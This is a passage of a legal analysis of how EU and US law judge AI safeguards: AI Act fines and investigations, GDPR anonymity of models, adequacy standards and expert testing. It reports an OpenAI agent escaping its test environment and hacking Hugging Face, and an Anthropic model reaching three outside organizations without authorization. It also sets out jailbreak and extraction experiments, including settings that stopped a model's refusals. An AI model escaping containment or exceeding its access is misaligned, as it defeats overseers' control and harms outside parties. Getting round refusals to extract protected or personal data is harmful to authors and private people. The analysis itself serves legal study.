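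Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies:

| Breach | Maximum fine | For a company with €20 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, including nudification | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and marking | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
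| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same ceilings for the nudification ban and the marking rule, but for small companies the lower figure applies to breaches involving AI systems. A nudification app with €2 million in turnover would risk a fine of at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of business. Authorities can also order a banned system off the market, which is probably the more serious threat to a small operator.

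The quality of a safeguard can affect both whether a company is fined and how much. Authorities must consider whether the company broke the rules deliberately or negligently and what it did to reduce the harm.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The spokesman also called the Act "fully enforced", but the high-risk duties don't apply until at least December 2027.

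### The first investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

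Two incidents from the summer may lead to the first ruling on safeguards. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

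Before the Commission can decide whether those environments were secure enough, it has to establish that the Act applies. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. They have a good argument if the agents ran on unreleased models, but a weaker one if the company already sells the model, because new tests on it come after its release.

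OpenAI and Anthropic signed a Code that requires safeguards throughout a model's life. The Commission can cite this against the companies in reply, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law. If the exemption does apply, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can harm outsiders during a test just as it can after release.

As of early December 2026, no authority or court was known to have decided whether any company's safeguards were adequate under the Act. The AI Office was still working out how to test models, and in November the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations. The first cases may not produce a decision on adequacy either. A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as stronger containment or outside testing, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case without finding that the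 earlier safeguards were unlawful.

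## How do safeguards affect a developer's position under data protection law?

A developer whose chatbot reveals a person's home address to a stranger can be liable under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the disclosure breaches none of the AI Act's duties on safeguards. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. Developers who train on web pages collect a great deal of it, including names, addresses and forum posts.

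Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. When a model is being trained, the controller is normally the developer. For the most serious breaches, national authorities can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation.

Technical measures affect the developer's position in three ways:

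1. If nobody can realistically get personal data out of a model, the model is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.
2. If the GDPR does apply, the developer needs a legal basis for training and running the model. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests", and good safeguards make that argument stronger.
3. Whatever its legal basis, the developer must design the system to protect personal data and keep the data secure.

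### When is a model anonymous?

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The DPC supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The EDPB, which consists mainly of the national data protection authorities, answered no that December. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities have to decide case by case. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but an authority that ignores it risks a binding decision from the EDPB.

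A model built to reveal its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used in training: that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through prompts, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB set no numerical threshold. Slides by the EDPB (2025) secretariat paraphrase the test as "very unlikely", which sounds slightly easier to meet but is no more precise.

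An authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any other information they can get. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can use.

Output filters help prevent people from extracting personal data through prompts, but the EDPB points out that they may be useless against someone with direct access to the model. A developer that releases its weights would therefore have to protect the data earlier, for example by removing names before training or by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights.

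The EDPB also lists attacks that a developer might test against:

- membership inference, which reveals whether a person's record was in the training data;
- attribute inference, which fills in an unknown detail about a person;
- regurgitation and exfiltration, which bring out training data;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work backwards from a model to the data behind it.

Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The EDPB therefore also wants authorities to look at how often and how well the developer tested.

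The developer should have documents on its safeguards to show the data protection authority. These include any data protection impact assessment, the advice of its data protection officer, the measures it took for each source of training data, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the documents don't confirm that the measures were effective, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted a name from the model.

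### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, one of Germany's regional authorities, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models contain no personal data. Its reason is that the models split text into tokens, so the surname Müller might become "Mü" and "ller", and the weights link these fragments only by probability. The paper argues that no single token points to a particular person, whereas a vehicle identification number or an exam answer does, which is why the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has treated both as personal data.

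This argument has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim that weights hold only general patterns, because a long enough series of likely fragments can form a sentence about Müller. The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even if a computer stores it in a form that hides the connection.

Hamburg's argument about effort is better. Under the CJEU's case law, information isn't personal data if identifying the person would be illegal or take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. Hamburg argued that extracting training data takes real expertise, and that an attacker also needs the original training data to distinguish a memorized fact from an invented one. But researchers have since extracted memorized text from some commercial models with plain requests, and an attacker can check an address in a phone book instead of the training data.

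Other German authorities have taken a different position. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The authority in Baden-Württemberg expects providers to assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data from a model's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

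If Hamburg is right, Müller can't demand that a developer delete his data from the model's weights, because the weights don't contain any. His rights cover only the chatbot's inputs and outputs, so a good output filter could give him everything he is entitled to. If the EDPB is right and the model has memorized his data, a filter hides the data but leaves it in the model.

### What *EDPS v SRB* changes

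In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on whether the same information can be personal data for one organization and not for another. According to CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the case arose after a Spanish bank collapsed and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected their comments and passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Deloitte didn't have the key.

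The CJEU held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Inside Privacy explains that whether coded data is personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The SRB couldn't use this to justify not telling people who would receive their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the duty to disclose recipients depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data.

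The ruling supports an earlier argument in Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that whether a language model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices could now say more confidently that, for that company, the model contains no personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees a possible benefit for training too, since some coded datasets may fall outside the GDPR for a developer that can't identify anyone in them.

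The ruling helps much less when a model has memorized a full name and address. A sentence containing both identifies the person by itself, whereas Deloitte needed a separate key to learn who had written a comment. The EDPB's opinion predates the ruling, and its reference to means available to "another person" may need narrowing for companies that only use a model. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* finds that the ruling doesn't fully match the EDPB's draft guidelines on coded data.

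### Legitimate interests and mitigating measures

A developer whose model isn't anonymous can rely on legitimate interests if it passes three tests. It must have a lawful and specific interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The EDPB accepts that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. A developer fails the second test if it could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data.

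Safeguards matter most in the third test, where the EDPB calls them mitigating measures. Before training, a developer can replace real names and e-mail addresses with fake ones, skip particularly intrusive websites, or wait before using the data so that people have time to object. After release, it can use output filters to keep the model from repeating its training data. It can also take reports of personal data the model has memorized and try to remove that data.

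A measure that the GDPR already requires doesn't count as mitigation. Anyone may object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their particular situation, so honoring such an objection doesn't count, but offering an opt-out that needs no reason can. Filters are harder to classify. A filter that the security rules already require can't also count in the developer's favor in the balancing test, and the EDPB leaves authorities to decide when the rules require one.

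In June 2024, under pressure from the DPC, Meta paused its plan to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier objection forms, removal of identifying details and output filtering, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). That month, a German appeals court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training. After a preliminary review, the court accepted Meta's legitimate interest and gave weight to the measures that reduced the effect on users.

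Developers may be barred from training on some data however good their safeguards are. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. An agent with access to someone's e-mail also reads messages from friends and colleagues, who may not know the agent exists. The DPC told the companies that such training doesn't comply with the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. The DPC didn't suggest that a filter would have changed its view.

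### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for training, an authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset. The authority can also order the developer to delete the model if that is proportionate. The EDPB considers how this affects later use of the model in three situations.

When a company trains and runs a model that still contains personal data, the data protection authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interests for that use, the earlier breach counts against the company.

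When another company runs the model, the authority asks whether that company properly checked the model's origins, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority had already found a breach. Filters that the company can't remove or bypass may help it in the balancing test.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. Data protection authorities can still punish the developer for the training. Anonymity is therefore very valuable to a developer with doubtful training data, who might pay a fine but keep the model. The EDPB warns that claiming a model is anonymous isn't enough.

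### Security and design duties

Four articles of the GDPR contain general duties that apply whatever the legal basis:

- Article 5 sets out principles, including accuracy, security and using no more data than necessary, and makes the controller responsible for proving that it follows them.
- Article 24 requires appropriate measures to comply with the GDPR.
- Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into a system from the design stage.
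- Article 32 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost.

The leading case on whether security measures are adequate is C-340/21, which began with a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. Personal data on more than six million people appeared online, and one of them sued because she feared that someone would misuse hers. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that courts can't infer from a breach alone that security was inadequate. They have to examine the measures themselves, and the data controller, here the agency, has to prove that they were appropriate.

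The controller has some freedom to choose its measures. It must manage the risk, but Freshfields notes that the GDPR doesn't require it to eliminate every risk. An expert's report may help but won't always be enough, according to Clifford Chance (2023). A developer might therefore lose if it can say only that it hired a reputable testing firm, while one that can explain its choices and show its results has a good chance of winning even after a leak.

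The tax agency case fits chatbot leaks better when someone uses a jailbreak to extract addresses, because that person resembles a hacker. Article 32 is the natural rule for those leaks. A user who gets an address in reply to an ordinary question hasn't bypassed any safeguard. In that situation, the injured person would do better to argue that the developer designed the system badly or had no legal basis for disclosing the address.

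### One address in a million attempts

Suppose a model has memorized the name and home address of Anna, who is hiding from a violent former partner. Testers ask the chatbot for her address a million times, and it answers correctly once.

If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, her former partner has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 693,000 attempts, a 63 percent chance after a million and a 95 percent chance after three million. At a hundredth of a cent each, a million attempts cost $100, which is hardly disproportionate for a man determined to find her. But if the developer limits each account to 1,000 attempts a day, that many attempts would take almost three years from one account.

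He also has to recognize the right answer. If the chatbot refused the other 999,999 times, he has just one address to check, so refusals, normally a good safeguard, make this leak more useful to him. If it invented a different address each time, he has a million addresses and no way to choose between them. This hides Anna better, but the invented addresses may breach the accuracy principle and could send him to a stranger's door.

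Releasing the weights makes the leak much worse, because anyone who downloads them could calculate how likely the model is to output each address in a town after Anna's name. If her address has a probability of one in a million and the rest are around one in a trillion, they could pick hers out without prompting the model a million times. The EDPB's test expressly covers this kind of probabilistic extraction, so a downloadable model would almost certainly not be anonymous.

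Now suppose the testers ask once about each of a million people and get one correct address. The overall rate is the same, but the model might reveal that one person's address every time anyone asks. An average like OpenAI's count of copied articles wouldn't prove anonymity, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every individual.

Strict limits on repeated requests strengthen the case that a hosted model is anonymous, but its developer would be unwise to depend on that argument. The low rate would still help in the balancing test, especially if the developer blocked Anna's address as soon as she complained. In a claim about security, the single leak wouldn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but the developer would still have to justify them. That would be hard if it had let one account ask for the same person's address a million times.

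Under Hamburg's view, the model contains nothing about Anna, but the developer would still have to justify the one answer that gave her address.

### Enforcement against chatbot developers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, temporarily barring OpenAI in March 2023 from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) mentions false information in ChatGPT's answers and the absence of any age filter among the reasons. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban in April 2023, and OpenAI soon introduced age checks and a way to opt out of training.

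In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis before training, had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had failed to report a data breach and had not properly carried out a public information campaign. The finding most directly about a safeguard was that OpenAI had breached Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR by launching ChatGPT without age checks.

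The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether any of those findings was right. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the DPC, even for breaches that were already over.

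A commentary on the ruling, *Establish, Then Escape?*, argues that this may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, because Ireland had no connection with the company at the time. The objection is serious because a developer could launch without safeguards and open an EU office only when a fine was close. But a 2019 EDPB opinion on transferring pending cases does support the court's reading. No appeal by the Garante had come to light by early December 2026.

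The Garante also fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly over its age checks. But as of March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly relied on pressure. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. This can improve safeguards quickly but produces few public rulings on which safeguards are adequate.

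False answers raise a different problem. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block answers about him, which would also hide accurate information. In March 2025 the group complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The same answer included true details, such as his home town.

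A filter can stop ChatGPT from repeating a false claim about someone without correcting the weights that produced it. That may be enough under the view of Hamburg's data protection authority that the accuracy duty covers only the output. Noyb argues that the false information may remain inside the model and that OpenAI has to remove it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would give safeguards a more explicit role. The proposal is separate from the Omnibus that changed the AI Act in July 2026 and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

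One amendment would add a version of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling to the definition of personal data. Information wouldn't be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this change.

Another would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI, unless people's rights outweigh those interests. Developers would have to protect any personal data remaining in the model from disclosure and give people an unconditional right to object. The measures that the EDPB now treats as possible extras would become legal requirements.

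The proposal would also make an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to effectively prevent the model from using it in outputs or disclosing it to others. A developer whose output safeguards didn't work would therefore have no right to keep the data under this exception.

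## How do courts and regulators decide whether a safeguard was good enough?

Laws usually describe an adequate safeguard with a word such as "effective", "appropriate" or "reasonable", and courts and regulators have to decide what the word means. They reach different answers mainly because they differ on five questions: whose behavior the safeguard has to withstand, what counts as a failure, when to judge the safeguard, what to compare it with, and who has to prove whether it was adequate.

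| Choice | US fair use | US design defect | EU product liability | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which user? | Mostly ordinary readers | Any foreseeable user, including a careless one | Any foreseeable user, including children | Foreseeable misusers and attackers | Anyone using means they are reasonably likely to use |
| What counts? | Protected text that reaches the public | Chance and severity of injury, weighed against cost | Less safety than the public may expect | Process and remaining risk, plus results for some duties | Risk to each individual |
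| Judged when? | Unsettled | Mostly at release | From release until the developer gives up control | Before release and throughout use | Continuously |
| Compared with what? | Limits in earlier cases, such as Google's snippets | A feasible alternative or consumer expectations | Public expectations and mandatory safety rules | State of the art, standards and the provider's own thresholds | State of the art and cost |
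| Who must prove it? | Developer | Usually the injured person, but often the developer in California | Injured person, with help from presumptions | Provider documents compliance, authority establishes a breach | Developer |

Which users a court or regulator considers often matters most, because the same safeguard can fail in one in a million ordinary conversations and in half of all expert attacks. The table simplifies this choice for fair use, because the Google Books court also considered what deliberate searching could retrieve. A developer can dispute how much weight deliberate tests deserve but can't dismiss them as irrelevant.

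A failure rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. If two chatbots each fail a hundred times a year, but one prints a paragraph from a cookbook while the other tells people to take a lethal dose of a drug, their safeguards aren't equally good. A jury in a product liability case can consider that difference, but a regulator who checks whether a company ran the required tests may not need to.

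The timing rules were developed for products like cars, whose design is fixed on the day of sale. A hosted chatbot stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can change it overnight. American courts could treat each new version as a new product, or treat the failure to improve an old version as negligence, but they haven't settled which approach to take with chatbots.

### Common practice and *The T.J. Hooper*

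Developers accused of weak safeguards will often argue that theirs were as good as other developers'. In a US negligence case, that is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the safeguards were good enough. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 shipping case about radios.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia toward New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter, at least three of them after receiving a weather forecast. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) reviewed a trial judge's finding that the two tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked radio receivers that would have warned them. The only radios on board belonged to the crew and didn't work.

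Judge Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios even though only one shipping line supplied them, in a passage that Whitney reprints in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for economics students. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must decide what care requires. He didn't need that principle to decide the case, because he found no settled custom either way. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and he was willing to say that they were right and the others "too slack".

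Courts have since relied on the passage in many kinds of cases. Cases citing the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) include Ohio litigation over a train derailment and a New York dispute over a trucker's duty to follow temperature instructions.

Under this case, an AI developer can't excuse a missing filter by showing that its rivals don't have one either, and a plaintiff can use a single rival's working filter as evidence. But Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, so a plaintiff still has to discuss cost. In the book experiment, GPT-4.1 almost always took far more attempts to jailbreak than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, according to Ahmed and colleagues. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could cite this as proof that stronger resistance was available. Anthropic could reply that the experiment didn't measure how many harmless requests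 GPT-4.1 refused in exchange.

Common practice can help a developer too. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver blamed a crash on his pickup truck's lack of electronic stability control. The California Supreme Court held that Toyota could show the jury that other manufacturers didn't make stability control standard on their pickups. Such evidence may be relevant to whether a design balanced risks and benefits sensibly, but it isn't a defense by itself.

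Courts have traditionally deferred to doctors in malpractice cases by letting the profession's customary practice set the standard of care. AI developers would have trouble claiming the same treatment because they have no licensing body and their practices change every few months.

### What technical standards can prove

Written standards seem like a better measure than custom because a court can read them. In the US, the main candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate.

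A developer that followed the NIST framework has decent evidence of an orderly process. But the framework doesn't set a minimum standard for how well a filter must work, so an injured person can accept that the company followed it and still argue that the filter was bad. Ignoring the framework isn't automatically negligent, although a company may have to explain to a jury why it skipped tests that a public agency recommends. Legislatures can give the framework more legal force. For example, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defense to some companies that substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile and discover their own violations through internal review.

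Harmonized standards carry more weight in the EU. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, an AI system that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers.

European standards for high-risk AI systems are far behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. They then decided to skip the final vote on an AI standard if an earlier consultation on the draft went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate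 the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. Any comments from the consultation are held over for the next version, so the first edition of a standard may contain weaknesses that somebody has already pointed out.

So far, only one standard creates a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026, and the presumption took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Because it concerns how a company organizes its work, a company could follow all of it and still sell a filter that misses much of what it should block. It mainly supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management, and doesn't settle whether a system is accurate or secure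 enough under Article 15.

Two draft standards, both sent out for comment in May 2026, would address adequacy more directly. One is the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The other, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity and is planned for publication in January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organizational measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If the final text does this well, it will be the closest thing in EU law to a general test of whether a safeguard can withstand attack.

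Neither draft will help developers of general-purpose models much. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for those models, so their developers have only the Code of Practice, and following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

These presumptions are in some tension with Hand's warning that a trade "may never set its own tests". CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and companies help to write their standards. A nongovernmental organization complained that the Commission hadn't done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 25, 2026) found no maladministration, noting that standards receive a meaningful review before the Commission approves them, but it urged more openness. Without a meaningful review, an industry could make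 its existing practices the basis for a legal presumption.

### Can an adequate safeguard become inadequate?

Attackers improve, so a safeguard that held in 2025 may not hold in 2027. Liu and colleagues argue that whether a use counts as fair could therefore change over time. If new attacks defeat the security that supported a fair use finding, the developer may have to update its safeguards or lose the defense.

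Liu and colleagues start with the book-scanning cases, where good security helped the defendants win. The Google Books court also accepted that copying, even for a transformative purpose, could harm a book's value if it exposed enough text to create a competing substitute. The paper also cites two image search cases, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which the search engines showed only small, low-resolution pictures that couldn't replace the originals. The search engines' defense would have been much weaker if they had shown larger, sharper pictures. On this reasoning, a chatbot's safeguards also keep its output from replacing the originals, and the defense weakens when the safeguards stop working.

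The claim in the paper's abstract that courts have "conditioned" fair use on adequate safeguards goes too far, since the courts in Bartz and Kadrey set no such condition. The more modest claim, that later failures may matter, is plausible for some acts and weak for others. If a company trained a model in 2023, a jailbreak invented in 2027 can't change why it copied the books. But training the next model or distributing the weights to new customers is a new act, and a court judging it could reasonably consider what the company knew by then. HathiTrust gives this some support, because the court left room for a new claim if the facts changed. No US court is known to have withdrawn fair use from an AI developer because its safeguards became outdated.

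The duty to keep safeguards up to date is much clearer in the EU, since the AI Act, the GDPR and the new Product Liability Directive can all hold a developer responsible for safeguards that become outdated after release. This duty is especially hard to meet for a developer that releases its model's weights, because it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

Developers can reply that an attack requiring unusual effort is weak evidence about market harm or whether they took ordinary care. The costs in the book experiment partly support them. After the jailbreak, it cost $119.97 to get nearly all of the Harry Potter novel out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody would spend that much to avoid buying a paperback. But Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about three quarters of the book for $2.44, without a jailbreak. The researchers still needed a program and carefully chosen settings, and the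 copy was missing many pages. The Gemini result is therefore better evidence that the safeguard was weak than that the publisher would lose a sale.

The effort needed can also fall quickly, since finding a jailbreak may take thousands of attempts but the next person may only have to copy it. A business can also weaken the safeguards without a jailbreak, through the kind of retraining that Liu and colleagues tested. Its users could then receive a novelist's sentences without asking for them, so the reply about unusual effort doesn't really fit that case.

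Developers should also have to guard against more determined users when the potential harm is worse. A reasonable company would plan for someone willing to spend a week getting working instructions for a nerve agent, even if very few people would do that. The developers' reply is therefore much stronger in copyright cases than in cases about physical safety.

### One chatbot under four laws

Juniper is a hypothetical chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers. In ordinary use, its safeguards fail in 2 of every million conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 200 failures a day, or 73,000 a year. When skilled testers attack it for up to two hours, they succeed 40 percent of the time. A failure might reveal a chapter of a novel, instructions for taking a dangerous drug dose, or a private person's home address.

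Suppose a novelist sues over the training. Under settled US law, the developer has to prove fair use, and the court must consider the effect on the novel's market. We can only infer how Juniper's numbers would affect the result. Google Books and Kadrey suggest that the low ordinary rate would help the developer considerably, unless a few books account for most of the failures and the novelist wrote one of them. The 40 percent figure would matter mainly if attackers could easily get long, coherent passages. The developer could still lose over pirated training copies or market dilution, however good its safeguards are.

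Suppose a 17-year-old is injured after following the drug instructions. If Juniper is a product, which is unsettled, the risk-utility test requires a jury to weigh the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it, so a low average failure rate can't defeat the claim by itself. The average may also hide a poor safeguard. If only 10 conversations in a million involve requests about dangerous doses, and both failures are among them, Juniper fails one such request in five, and the plaintiff would cite that rate against the developer's figure of two failures in a million conversations.

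How the teenager got the answer would probably matter more than either number, though this is also an inference. If he spent two hours following instructions from a hacking forum, the developer would have a decent argument that he shared the fault. That argument would be much weaker if he simply claimed to be writing a story.

The AI Act's duties depend on what kind of model Juniper uses. Article 55 applies only to models that pose systemic risk, and it requires their developers to test them adversarially and reduce the risks. Nobody knows yet whether a 40 percent success rate for attackers would breach this duty, because no authority is known to have ruled on a comparable figure. A leaked chapter isn't a systemic risk, so the AI Office would probably want separate figures for each kind of harm. If testers got real help with a biological weapon in 40 percent of their attempts, the developer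 would struggle to justify keeping Juniper on the market.

The attack results would hurt the developer's case most under the GDPR. If testers can get real addresses in an afternoon, it is a fairly safe inference that the model would almost certainly fail the EDPB's test for anonymity, so the GDPR would apply. Under settled law, the developer would then have to justify its security measures, though a leak alone wouldn't prove them inadequate. The low leak rate in ordinary use should help the developer argue that it has a legitimate interest. In judging security, a regulator would probably care more about what the developer did once it knew that two-hour attacks often worked.

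### Judges depend on other people's tests

Judges can't easily check a figure like 40 percent themselves, so they rely on experts, and in the US each side usually hires its own. In federal court, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have also considered whether anybody has tested the method and how often it produces errors.

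The book experiment would probably do well by that standard. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it. Their method failed to extract that book, which is good evidence that the method doesn't mistake a model's inventions for memorized text.

But two experts can use sound methods and reach opposite conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to continue when the team requested up to 1,000 tokens at a time, but the refusals stopped when the team reduced the limit to 250. An expert who tested only the longer setting could honestly tell a court that the safeguard worked. The team also tried nine combinations of settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the amount of text varied considerably. An expert who reported only the combination that yielded the most text would make the safeguard look weaker than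 most users would find it. A judge should therefore ask each expert how many settings they tried and what happened with the ones they didn't report.

Outside experts also see less than the developer does. Ahmed and colleagues could send prompts and read replies, but they couldn't see the probabilities the models assigned to each word. The developer has those, along with its filter logs and its own test results. It also decides how long a model stays available. By November 29, 2025, less than three months after the team reported its findings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. A plaintiff who wants to test what users had a year earlier may need a court to order the developer to preserve the old version, including its filters, because the weights alone wouldn't show how the complete product behaved.

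A neutral expert could help. U.S. federal judges can appoint one but rarely do, while German courts normally choose the expert themselves. To be of much use, the expert would also need access to the version in dispute, the relevant logs, and a set of test prompts the developer hadn't seen.

If nobody gets that access, the burden of proof may decide the case. If the two sides' experts are equally convincing about whether the safeguard was adequate, the developer loses that point in a fair use or data security case. In a design-defect case in most US states, the injured person loses it, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. California's approach and the EU's presumptions are fairer here, because they put more of the risk of missing test results on the company that could have produced them.

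## Do these rules reward testing or not knowing?

When a developer tests a safeguard, it creates a record of how often the safeguard fails, which an injured person or a copyright owner may later use in court. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to test only if they expect to pay more for failures they never looked for than for failures they found but couldn't fully fix.

Testing is usually worthwhile when engineers can repair the flaw cheaply. The difficult cases involve weaknesses that nobody can remove completely. AISI's record of finding jailbreaks suggests that such weaknesses are common in AI.

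### How a test result can hurt a developer

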